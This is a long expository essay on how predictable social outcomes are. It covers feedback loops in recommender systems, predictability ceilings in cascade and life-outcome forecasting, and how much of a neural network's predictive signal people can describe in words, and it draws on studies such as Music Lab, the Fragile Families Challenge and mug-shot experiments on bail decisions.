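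The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their error is not a simple bowl-shaped function of their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm that learns as data arrive will converge to stability if the gap between its average error and that of the best fixed model, chosen in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

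A stable model can still predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model find the one with the highest error, once each model's effect on the data is counted. So if a platform's forecasts stop changing after many rounds of retraining, that is poor evidence that the network has found a lasting regularity in society, because the users and the model may only have adjusted to each other.

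### Forecasts that nobody reads

X's ranking model can make its own forecasts come true, even if nobody reads them. If it predicts that people won't reply to a post and ranks the post too low for them to see, they can't reply to it.

Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and 2 per cent of the people who see either one will like it. A model scores the first slightly higher, so the platform shows it to 1,000 people and the second to 100. The first gets about 20 likes and the second about 2. A forecast that the first would be ten times as popular comes true, but only because the platform showed it to ten times as many people. If the model predicts likes per view, its error could be detected from these records, but if it predicts total likes, the records would match its forecast.

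*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the best recent test. In a 2022 campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped doing so for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with about 2 per cent of the control group.

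The campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use, but during the campaign week late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the ranking system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It therefore rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected little data that could correct the estimate. These users' responses to the boosted clips provided new data, and the system began recommending more celebrity videos.

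The platform assigned users at random, so the study gives strong evidence that the boost caused the extra use. The evidence for the explanation is less direct. Recommendations did shift towards related content, but this may be partly because the clips gave users a new taste for celebrities and the system responded to it. Either way, the platform's records from before the campaign were a poor guide to what these users would watch given the chance.

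*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a randomised test on Netflix. For five weeks, the researchers gave each of eight groups of about a million users more recommendations from one category, such as films or programmes in a certain language. They wanted to check that their statistical model measured the effect of recommendations separately from what viewers would have chosen anyway.

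Older evidence suggests that this separation matters. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) estimated that only about a quarter of the clicks on product-page recommendations happened because of the recommendation. That came to roughly 8 per cent of all traffic, an upper limit according to the study. A video feed probably influences users more than product recommendations do, because the next video starts playing as soon as the user swipes.

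*Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring this influence by swapping the first and second items on a page and seeing how much people's choices change. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, explains that this gives a minimum for a platform's power, as long as one user's clicks don't affect another's. On a social network they often do, and a small change in what a few people see can start a cascade, so a test that compares individual users may miss much of the effect.

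### Names that change the people they describe

Naming a group, like publishing a forecast, can change the behavior of the people described. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished *indifferent* kinds, such as stones, which stay the same whatever people call them, from *interactive* kinds, which change because people use the classification. He called this change the *looping effect*. If a platform starts calling some of its users "superfans", some of them may post more to deserve the title and others may stop because it embarrasses them, so the category may end up describing different people.

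In the *Sociologica* essay *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) uses Hacking's distinction to argue that machine learning is unlikely to transform social science by itself. In his view, models learn from classifications fixed in their data, while social classifications vary between places and change over time. The British and American censuses, for example, record race and ethnicity in fundamentally different ways. He thinks better data collection can't solve this, because the instability is part of what social categories are.

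His argument is strongest against models that take categories such as class or race as inputs. X's model learns from a history of actions and needs no label for the kind of person a user is. The argument still partly applies, because "like" and "block" are categories too, and users can change what they mean by them. If people start liking posts just to show that they have read them, a new model trained on old likes will predict less accurately.

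Pardo-Guerra also says that one condition for a real break with existing social science is that computational analysis produces new categories, not just new measures of old ones. People who believe in hidden patterns hope for something similar. But a sociologist who published such a category would also give it to the people it describes, which could start the looping effect.

### Whether an unnamed pattern lasts longer

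A pattern may seem more stable if nobody can name it, because people can't live up to a label they have never heard and can't easily cheat a rule they don't know. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants try to look safer by adjusting features such as their number of open credit lines, each in proportion to the weight the model gives it. Real applicants could do this only if they had some idea of the weights.

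This protection is limited because people can respond to a pattern without understanding it. Someone who makes videos can try twenty versions of an opening and keep the one that spreads furthest. They might then be exploiting a direction in the network that neither they nor the engineers could describe. The platform can also change the pattern by acting on it. If it shows different posts to users who score high on an unnamed direction, those users may come to behave differently, even if nobody tells them that they belong to a group.

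Unnamed patterns also drift for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as users leaving or joining, slang changing, or engineers redesigning the app. Perdomo and colleagues note that *concept drift*, the general term for changes in the data a model has to predict, covers all these causes as well as performative effects. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect when a model's own predictions cause the drift.

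Naming a pattern doesn't always destroy it. If a network detects that people post less in the month after moving house, publishing this will probably change very little, because people who have just moved have no reason to care. A name is more likely to matter when people want to belong to the group it describes or to avoid it. If they want to belong, the pattern may grow stronger, as with Palacio-Vera's trackers. People can also start using the name for anyone who seems similar, so that it no longer matches the distinction the network still uses.

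An experiment could separate the effects of ordinary drift, silent use and publication. Suppose forecasts based on one direction in a network are right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers randomly divide a few hundred separate communities on a platform into three groups. In the first, the platform doesn't use the direction or tell anyone about it. In the second, it uses the direction to rank posts without telling anyone. In the third, it ranks posts the same way and also publishes a description of the pattern. If accuracy after six months is 66, 62 and 55 per cent, ordinary drift accounts for a loss of four percentage points, silent use for another four, and the published description for another seven.

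The third group would need a description that people understand, so researchers could run the full test only on patterns that somebody had already put into words. If nobody can describe a pattern, they could still compare the first two groups to learn how much the pattern changes when the platform acts on it.

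## How predictable social outcomes are

A network can find a hidden pattern in social life only if some of what happens is predictable and existing models don't already capture it. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach from the information available beforehand. If existing models already come close to that ceiling, the hidden regularity premise fails, however good the network is.

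Many researchers measure accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. A forecaster who predicts the average outcome for every case scores 0, and one who predicts every outcome exactly scores 1.

A forecast's R² can fall short of 1 because of chance, missing data or a weak model. Suppose a model predicts how widely each post will spread, and the total variation is 100 units. Chance accounts for 35 of them, because the same post in the same circumstances would spread further on some occasions than on others. Another 25 depend on things nobody recorded, such as what else was in the news that hour. The records could explain the remaining 40, but the model explains only 30 of them. Its R² is therefore 0.30, while the highest R² possible with these records is 0.40. Better records could raise that limit to at most 0.65.

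A network that found a regularity the model missed could close up to 10 units of the gap between the model and the ceiling. But engineers see only the 0.30, and they can't tell from it whether they are missing 10 units or none.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides expected squared prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation among people who are identical on every recorded feature. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction for those people and their true average. Missing data and chance both count as irreducible error, since the records alone aren't enough to separate them. Better records can reduce the part that comes from missing data, so the word "irreducible" is a little misleading.

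### The same songs in eight worlds

The most direct way to measure the role of chance is to run the same events several times from the same starting conditions and compare the outcomes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most of these people were recruited from a site for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

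The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no download counts. Better songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore, and the worlds differed even more.

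Salganik and colleagues concluded that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, so knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove it. That seems right for anything a record company could find out in advance. But the worlds had different visitors arriving in different orders, and someone who knew every visitor's taste and arrival order might have forecast more, though no real forecaster has that information.

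A toy model shows how copying makes outcomes unpredictable at the start and much easier to predict soon afterwards. Two equally good songs begin with one download each. Each new visitor downloads one of them, with a probability equal to that song's share of the downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, but the first song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Before anyone visits, the best forecast is 50 per cent, and its R² is 0. After n visitors, a forecaster who knows only the download counts, and nothing about music or people, can reach an R² of n/(n + 2), averaged over many runs. That is 0.83 after ten visitors and 0.98 after a hundred.

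### Forecasting a cascade after it starts

*A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forecasts made before an item appears from forecasts made after "peeking" at its early spread. Forecasts made after peeking may score well only because the forecaster can see which item is already ahead.

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied public photos that people and organisations had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. They tried to predict which of 150,572 photos with at least five reshares would reach ten. Among reshare cascades that reach some size k, the fraction that go on to reach a larger size x is roughly k/x, so about half of them double and a random guess is right about half the time.

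Their model was right 79.5 per cent of the time. It reached 78 per cent using only timing, such as how quickly the first reshares arrived, but just 55.8 per cent using only the photo and its caption. It was more accurate on photos from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public figures (over 80 per cent) than on photos from ordinary users (just under 70 per cent). Accuracy also rose as a cascade grew, so it was easier to predict whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten.

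Cheng and colleagues also compared cascades that began with identical photos. One or a few copies of a photo typically got most of the reshares. Given the early spread of ten copies, the model identified the one that would grow largest 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. This fits the toy model, in which early counts help predict the outcome even when the content is the same. But different people had uploaded the copies at different times, so chance can't account for all of the variation, whereas in Music Lab it accounts for nearly all of it.

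Photos that spread quickly at first tend to keep spreading. This was the most useful information for prediction, and it is easy to put into words. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, usually did only slightly better than logistic regression, a less flexible model that uses a weighted sum. That is some evidence against a large hidden pattern, but all the models used features that the researchers had designed, so none could find a pattern that those features left out.

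Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can also make cascades look more predictable than they are. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which four types of features were enough to classify items with 84 per cent accuracy but did poorly at predicting exact popularity.

### Forecasting a cascade before it starts

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict, before anyone had retweeted a tweet, how many retweets it would get. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular English-language sites. They trained random forests on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

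| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| The site, topic and other facts about the link | Close to 0 |
| The same, plus how earlier tweets of the link had done | Below 0.05 |
| Follower count and other basic facts about the user | Close to 0.2 |
| Facts about the user, plus the average retweets of their past tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete records | Up to 0.48 |

The user's past average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is chance. They may be right, but their description of the content was crude. A topic guessed from the title of a link doesn't tell you whether the article is funny, and a model that could read the article might do better.

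They also ran a simulation to find the ceiling under ideal conditions. They built an artificial network of 7 million accounts and gave each post a contagiousness, meaning the average number of new shares that each share produces. The forecasts used the exact contagiousness of each post and the identity of the account that posted it first, so only chance could cause errors. Over 8 billion simulated cascades, the ceiling was about 0.93 when every post was equally contagious and the settings matched the average cascade size on Twitter.

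The highest possible R² fell sharply when posts differed in contagiousness. It was 0.60 when contagiousness averaged 0.20 and varied by 15 per cent between posts, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact value. Martin and colleagues suggest this is because more contagious posts start larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more by chance.

Slight uncertainty about quality also lowers the maximum accuracy of forecasts. In another run, every post had a contagiousness of 0.3, but the forecaster had only a noisy estimate of it. When the typical error grew from 20 to 30 per cent of the true value, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. The success of content that looks almost equally appealing can therefore be very hard to forecast.

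These numbers depend on a simple model of sharing, in which each share has the same independent chance of reaching each neighbour. Martin and colleagues accept that a more realistic model might give different limits. R² is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades, so a forecaster could rank ordinary posts well and still score badly after missing one of them.

### What a person's contacts reveal

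Individual behaviour can also be predicted only up to a limit. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how well any program could predict the next word a Twitter user would write, using about 30.9 million posts by 927 users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most.

They didn't build a predictor. They estimated the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next word once you have seen the earlier ones. A typical user's was about 6.6 bits, the same as choosing among 2^6.6, or about 97, equally likely words. They then used Fano's inequality to turn this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If the best program is right with probability Π, and the user has a vocabulary of 5,000 words, then:

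uncertainty ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(4,999)

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the program is right. The other term covers the case where it is wrong and any of the other 4,999 words could be the right one. With an uncertainty of 6.6 bits, Π can be at most about 0.54, close to the average of 53 per cent that Bagrow and colleagues report.

Past posts from eight or nine of a user's contacts gave as high a limit on predictive accuracy as the user's own past posts. Extrapolating to many more contacts, the researchers estimated a limit of about 61 per cent from the contacts' posts alone and 64 per cent with the user's posts included. They concluded that a platform could keep 95 per cent of its potential accuracy in predicting someone who had deleted their account.

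That figure is less striking when compared with the result for strangers. When the researchers replaced the contacts with randomly chosen users, the limit levelled off at 51.2 per cent, four-fifths of 64. People who write in English use many of the same words and phrases, whoever their friends are. Using real contacts instead raised the limit by about ten percentage points.

Actual accuracy could be far below these limits. If a user were choosing among 97 equally likely words, the best guess would be right about 1 per cent of the time, although the formula gives an upper limit of 54 per cent. The result therefore leaves plenty of room for a hidden pattern but is not evidence that one exists. The result also covers only the information in these posts, whereas a language model would also use what it had learned from other text.

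### Forecasting lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, from surveys covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. For grades, the teams could train their models on data from 2,121 children, and the organisers scored the predictions on other children, whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

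The best R² for grades was 0.19, and the other outcomes were also hard to predict. Garip (2020) noted in a commentary that even the best predictions were not much better than those of standard regressions with a few variables chosen by experts. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

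A low R² is harder to interpret when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that only 6 per cent of the training cases involved an eviction, compared with 21 per cent for a layoff, which makes the R² values difficult to compare. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 24 per cent, while the risk for the rest is 4 per cent. Its R² is only about 0.06, but a housing charity would still find it useful to know which families had six times the risk.

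Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what the best model for grades had missed. They deliberately included many children who had done much better or much worse than predicted, and carried out 114 interviews with 73 people.

Bella had a happy early childhood, but her father died after the surveys the teams used. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles was predicted to get a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, in a term when he was doing online school from the basement and playing video games. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available, but the relationship was far worse than that.

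All these explanations use ordinary concepts. The model lacked information because a survey that ended at age nine could not record a later death, and nobody had asked about Lola's neighbour. But interviews were unlikely to turn up any other kind of explanation, since people can report only causes that they can put into words. It is also easy to find a reason for a bad grade once you know the grade. The researchers partly guarded against this by not telling the main interviewer the child's actual or predicted grades.

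They also found good reasons to expect learning error. Suppose an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and the model used them only one at a time or in pairs. It would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from about 2,000 children. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions could reduce the irreducible error, but the model would then have even more numbers to estimate.

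### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent results vary greatly with the information available. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), several machine-learning algorithms combined predicted people's age at death from core sociodemographic facts with an R² of 0.013. Most of the predictions fell between 76 and 82, so they barely distinguished people who died early from those who lived very long.

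*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used much richer material, essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Predictions from the essays were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessments. This gives some support to the premise of hidden regularities, because raw text may hold useful information that standard variables leave out. But the result comes from a single generation, and the researchers say further work needs to establish what in the essays made the predictions possible. Vocabulary and spelling might explain much of their accuracy.

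Some companies hope that language models can stand in for people in surveys and market research. One of them, Simile, says it is developing a model to predict human behaviour in any situation. Stafford's 2026 newsletter *Predicting human behaviour* draws on a talk by Dokyun Lee to explain why this may not work. People most want forecasts about new situations, for which there is no data to check the model against. Standard tests may already be in the training data, so a model can appear to predict answers it has only memorised. Small changes in the wording of a question can also reverse a model's answer.

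Stafford gives no accuracy figures, and his argument may be too strong. A new product often combines familiar things, and a model could learn something useful about the product from them. One reader replied that models of crowd behaviour already make reasonably accurate predictions, and that Stafford doesn't explain why language models couldn't improve them. Researchers could settle some of the disagreement by recording a model's forecasts before the events happen, which would rule out memorised answers.

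The cascade results are much older, from data collected in 2013 and 2015 and models that used hand-designed features. Current neural networks may predict cascades better because they can read a post and learn from a user's whole history. But cascades may also be harder to predict now that ranking algorithms have more influence over who sees a post.

### Little hidden pattern, or too little data

When a complex model barely beats a simple one, there may be few patterns left to find. The Fragile Families Challenge seems to support this. Its 160 teams tried many methods, but the choice of method had little effect on prediction error, which depended much more on the family being predicted.

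But a shortage of data can produce the same tie. Suppose a post trends only when an odd number of 20 accounts share it, and always does then. That rule predicts every post, but a general-purpose network trained on 2,000 posts would probably do no better than a coin toss, and neither would a regression. With 2,121 children and nearly 13,000 variables, the Challenge can't rule out a pattern of this kind.

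Martin and colleagues had data on 852 million tweets, so their result is harder to attribute to a small sample. But they reduced each tweet to a short list of facts. If an article spreads because of its wording, no one could discover that from data that leave the wording out.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by training both kinds of model on samples of increasing size. If a network's lead over a regression in R² grows from, say, zero with 1,000 cases to 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.06 with 100,000, the smaller samples were too small to reveal a pattern. If both models level off at the same R², the records probably contain little more that either could learn, though better records might. Researchers can also estimate the ceiling separately by comparing cases that are identical on every recorded feature, but any two families are very unlikely to match on all 12,942 features.

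The evidence so far suggests that the usual variables, such as income, follower counts and past popularity, are unlikely to contain a large hidden pattern. It has much less bearing on long, raw records of what people write and do, where a neural network would have the best chance of finding one. The essay results suggest that such records can contain information the usual variables lack.

### Why many cascades can be easier to forecast than one

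A model may predict the average size of many cascades well even when there is a low limit on how well it can predict a single one. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model by Bakshy and colleagues that had an R² of about 0.34 for individual cascades. For predicted and actual sizes on average, R² was about 0.98.

Averaging can produce an improvement this large. Suppose a forecast accounts for 34 of 100 units of variation and the other 66 are luck. If you average 100 posts with the same forecast, and their luck is independent, the variation due to luck falls from 66 units to 0.66. R² is then 34/34.66, or 0.98.

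Averaging over a group of posts doesn't remove luck that all the posts share. Suppose the posts in each group are all about the same football match, and 6.6 of the 66 units depend on how exciting that match turns out to be. Those 6.6 units remain however many posts you add to a group, so R² can't rise above 34/40.6, or about 0.84.

The overall shape of an outcome can also be easier to predict than its details. In both Music Lab experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently. Someone who knew this could confidently predict that showing download counts would make the hits bigger, without knowing which songs would be hits. Similarly, Lundberg and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate the average life outcome for a group well even when the people in it vary widely.

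This leaves room for hidden regularities in whole communities or networks, but an AI model may have trouble learning them from so few examples. A platform produces millions of posts a day but has only one history. Ten years of monthly figures on political division give just 120 cases, and neighbouring months will often be similar. Predicting that next month will resemble this one might also work well, in which case outcomes could be highly predictable and an AI model would still improve little on that simple forecast.

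Size alone doesn't make a network predictable either. In the toy model with two songs, the final share is just as uncertain before the first visit with a million visitors as with a thousand. Averaging over a thousand separate worlds would remove this uncertainty.

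## How much of a successful predictor people can put into words

A network's accuracy doesn't show whether people could describe the patterns it uses. Researchers can test this by listing features that people can state in words, such as "the post is a video" or "the author has many followers", and measuring how much of the network's success those features reproduce. The named share is the part of a model's predictive signal that such features account for. If it is close to 100 per cent, very little of the signal could come from patterns that people cannot put into words.

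### Two ways to measure the named share

Researchers can compare the named features with the network's predictions by finding the weighted sum of those features that comes closest to the predictions and reporting its R². They can also use the named features to predict the actual outcomes, and divide the gain in accuracy by the network's gain.

The share of the variation in a network's forecasts that people can explain in words can be very different from the share of its accuracy that they can explain. Suppose a network's forecasts of how far posts spread have a variance of 10 units. Four units come from whether a post is a video, which does affect how far it spreads, and six come from quirks of the training data. Whether a post is a video then explains only 40 per cent of the variation in the forecasts. But someone who used that fact alone would forecast new posts at least as well as the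 network, because the other six units only add error.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose nine of the 10 units come from caption length, which has no effect on spread, and one comes from an unnamed pattern that does affect it. Caption length then explains 90 per cent of the forecasts but none of their accuracy.

The share of accuracy matters more here, since a hidden pattern in society has to help with forecasting, but it can also mislead. A list of named features might match the network's R² of 0.2 by using follower counts while the network uses the wording of posts. The share would then be 100 per cent, even though the list described nothing in the network. Researchers can detect this by putting the named features and the network's prediction into one regression. If R² stays at 0.2, the network's prediction adds nothing to the list, whereas a rise to 0.4 means that the two account for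 entirely separate parts of the outcome.

### Completeness

Economists have a measure much like the share of accuracy. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, wanted to know how much of the predictable variation in people's choices a theory captures. They defined its completeness as:

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

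The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. In one data set, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The table has one row per lottery and predicts the average answer, which is close to the best possible prediction from the prizes and odds alone.

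The naive rule had an error of 103.81 and the table an error of 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people weigh probabilities unevenly, had an error of 67.38. The theory therefore reduced the naive rule's error by 36.43, compared with 38.23 for the table, which makes its completeness 95 per cent. Nearly all of the theory's error arises because different students gave different answers to the same lottery.

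Other theories did worse. A model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 67 or 68 per cent complete on two sets of games, and 97 per cent complete on games where one move was clearly better than the rest. In another task, people wrote strings of eight heads and tails that were supposed to look like random coin tosses. The best model for predicting the eighth entry from the first seven was only 24 per cent complete.

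The missing 76 per cent is a large gap in the theory, but anyone can read the lookup table that fills it. Seven tosses have only 128 possible patterns, so the table has 128 lines, each giving how often people wrote heads after a particular sequence. This is at worst unwieldy to write out. An incomplete theory is therefore good evidence of hidden regularities, but very weak evidence that people can't put them into words.

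Nobody can build such a table for photographs or posts, because hardly any two are identical. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that researchers often use the error of a flexible learning algorithm instead. The formula then gives the share of the algorithm's gain in accuracy that the named features achieve. This share may overstate completeness, because the algorithm may not achieve all of the possible gain. If the named features achieve 80 per cent of the algorithm's gain, and the algorithm achieves half of the possible gain, the named features are only 40 per cent complete. The same paper reports that several economic models are nearly complete on this test and that others fall far short.

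A theory can also get a high score because it can fit anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure called restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit made-up data sets. A list of 10,000 named features with freely adjustable weights would fit most of them. So the named share is informative only if researchers measure it on cases they did not use to set the weights.

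### Faces and jail decisions

The most thorough attempt to name the patterns a network had found concerns American judges. A day or two after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, built a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. They trained it on 22,696 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and tested it on 9,604 others.

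Judges jailed 23.3 per cent of the defendants. The rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail than in the quarter with the lowest. The network predicts what judges do, not who commits crimes, whereas Wu and Zhang's network sorted ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal".

The network is still a weak predictor. It explains 3.3 per cent of the variation in decisions, and it gives a random jailed defendant a higher predicted chance of jail than a random released one 62.5 per cent of the time. A model that also used the charge, the criminal record and other facts reached 78 per cent. But the network did better than people at predicting decisions from the photos. When participants saw pairs of mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed, they were right only 51.4 per cent of the time, even when they were paid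 for correct answers.

Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked whether the network's predictions merely reflected what researchers already knew. They collected each defendant's gender, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the person looked. Together with the participants' guesses, these explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5 per cent.

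To name more of what the network was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a way to show it to people. Highlighting the important pixels didn't work, because a feature such as age involves almost the whole face. So they trained a generative adversarial network to make realistic mug shots. One part of such a system generates images, another classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. Ludwig and Mullainathan then took a generated face and changed it in small steps that raised the predicted chance of jail while keeping the face realistic. In one resulting pair, the predicted chances were 13 and 41 per cent.

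A trial run with age suggested that the method worked. When the faces in each pair differed in predicted age, participants picked the older one 97.8 per cent of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail. They guessed which face had the higher chance and found out after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy began close to chance and rose to nearly 70 per cent. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked them what differed between the faces, nearly 40 per cent described how well-groomed the person was.

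A different group of 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming, and the network did predict a lower chance of jail for better-groomed defendants. Using outsiders for both steps was sensible because researchers who study such images themselves may see their own ideas in them.

In a second round, Ludwig and Mullainathan retrained the network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone. New participants looked at these pairs, and about 22 per cent of their comments described a wider or fuller face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". Judges released heavy-faced defendants more often.

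Good grooming and a heavy face are familiar concepts, but their link with jailing was apparently news even to people who work with defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming, and there was one comment about something like a heavy face.

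### How much the two names added

The two shares give quite different impressions of how much remains unnamed.

| What goes into the regression | R² for the network's predictions | R² for judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | 0.2195 | 0.0162 |
| Known features, people's guesses and "well-groomed" | 0.2361 | 0.0183 |
| The same, plus "heavy-faced" | 0.2727 | 0.0218 |
| The network's prediction alone | 1 | 0.0331 |
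| All named features, guesses and the network's prediction | 1 | 0.0387 |

Adding the two new features raised the explained share of the network's predictions from 22.3 to 27.3 per cent, leaving almost three-quarters unexplained. But in predicting real decisions, the named features and guesses together achieved 66 per cent of the network's R². On the ranking measure, where chance is 50 per cent, they scored 60.1 per cent and the network scored 62.5, so they achieved about 81 per cent of the network's improvement over chance.

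We can't attribute the whole rise in R² from 0.0162 to 0.0218 to the new features, because the second figure also includes people's guesses. The features added at least 0.0035, the amount "heavy-faced" contributed when it was added last, and at most 0.0056. That is between 11 and 17 per cent of the network's R², which seems respectable for two rounds of asking people what they see.

The 66 per cent probably overstates how much of the network people have described. A regression that includes everything has an R² of 0.0387, which is 0.0169 more than the named features and guesses reach without the network. So about half of the network's 0.0331 is information that the features and guesses don't supply. The people rating faces also picked up something the network had not fully learned, since "heavy-faced" still helped to predict decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the network's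 prediction.

Some of the unnamed variation in the predictions is probably error. When the predicted chance of jail rose by 10 percentage points, the actual rate rose by only about 7. If each prediction were the correct chance plus an independent error, about 30 per cent of the variation in the predictions would be error and would contain no pattern to name.

Poor measurement also makes named features look less important than they are. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photo correlated at only 0.14, and Ludwig and Mullainathan averaged about 11 ratings per photo. If the raters' errors were independent, that average would capture about 64 per cent of the variation in grooming as people generally see it. Perfect ratings would then explain about 3.9 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, up from 2.5 per cent with the real ratings.

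Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two features because they only wanted to show that the method could be repeated, so half of the network's accuracy remains unnamed partly because they stopped there. That half could still contain a pattern people can't express, but their method couldn't have found one because it relies on people to name each discovery. They acknowledge that "whole new concepts that humans do not yet understand cannot be produced".

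In 360 forecasts from mug shots, the 15 professionals' guesses explained about as much of the judges' decisions as the network did (0.0165 against 0.0166). Together, the two explained 0.0338, about the sum. The sample is small, but it suggests that the professionals were using different information from the network. They couldn't fully describe that information, so people, like machines, can make predictions from patterns that nobody has put into words.

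### Turning sparse features into English

Asking dozens of people to look at morphed faces is slow, and text doesn't morph so easily. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates the search for text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each text's embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, records which features are active in each text.
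2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference in English.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two plain examples: headlines that mention surprise or shock got more engagement, and reviews that mention food safety gave restaurants lower ratings. Movva and colleagues also looked for concepts that distinguish the parties in speeches to Congress.

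*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends this use of sparse autoencoders against a series of disappointing results. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used sparse features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's own representations. Peng and colleagues reply that in those tasks the researcher already knows which concept to look for. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know, because the autoencoders provide a long list of candidate concepts to search.

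Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer beforehand. The concept may be familiar, as surprise is. Their examples therefore resemble the well-groomed defendants, in that a link nobody had noticed involves a concept everybody has. This supports the hidden regularity premise but counts mildly against inexpressibility.

Their explanation for the disappointing results also matters for the named share. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the representation it rewrites, so it loses some information before anyone tries to describe anything. Later steps lose more. Suppose forecasts of engagement have these R² values on new headlines:

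| What the forecast uses | R² |
|---|---|
| The raw embedding | 0.20 |
| All the sparse features | 0.18 |
| The 20 best sparse features | 0.12 |
| A language model's yes-or-no answers to the 20 English descriptions | 0.09 |

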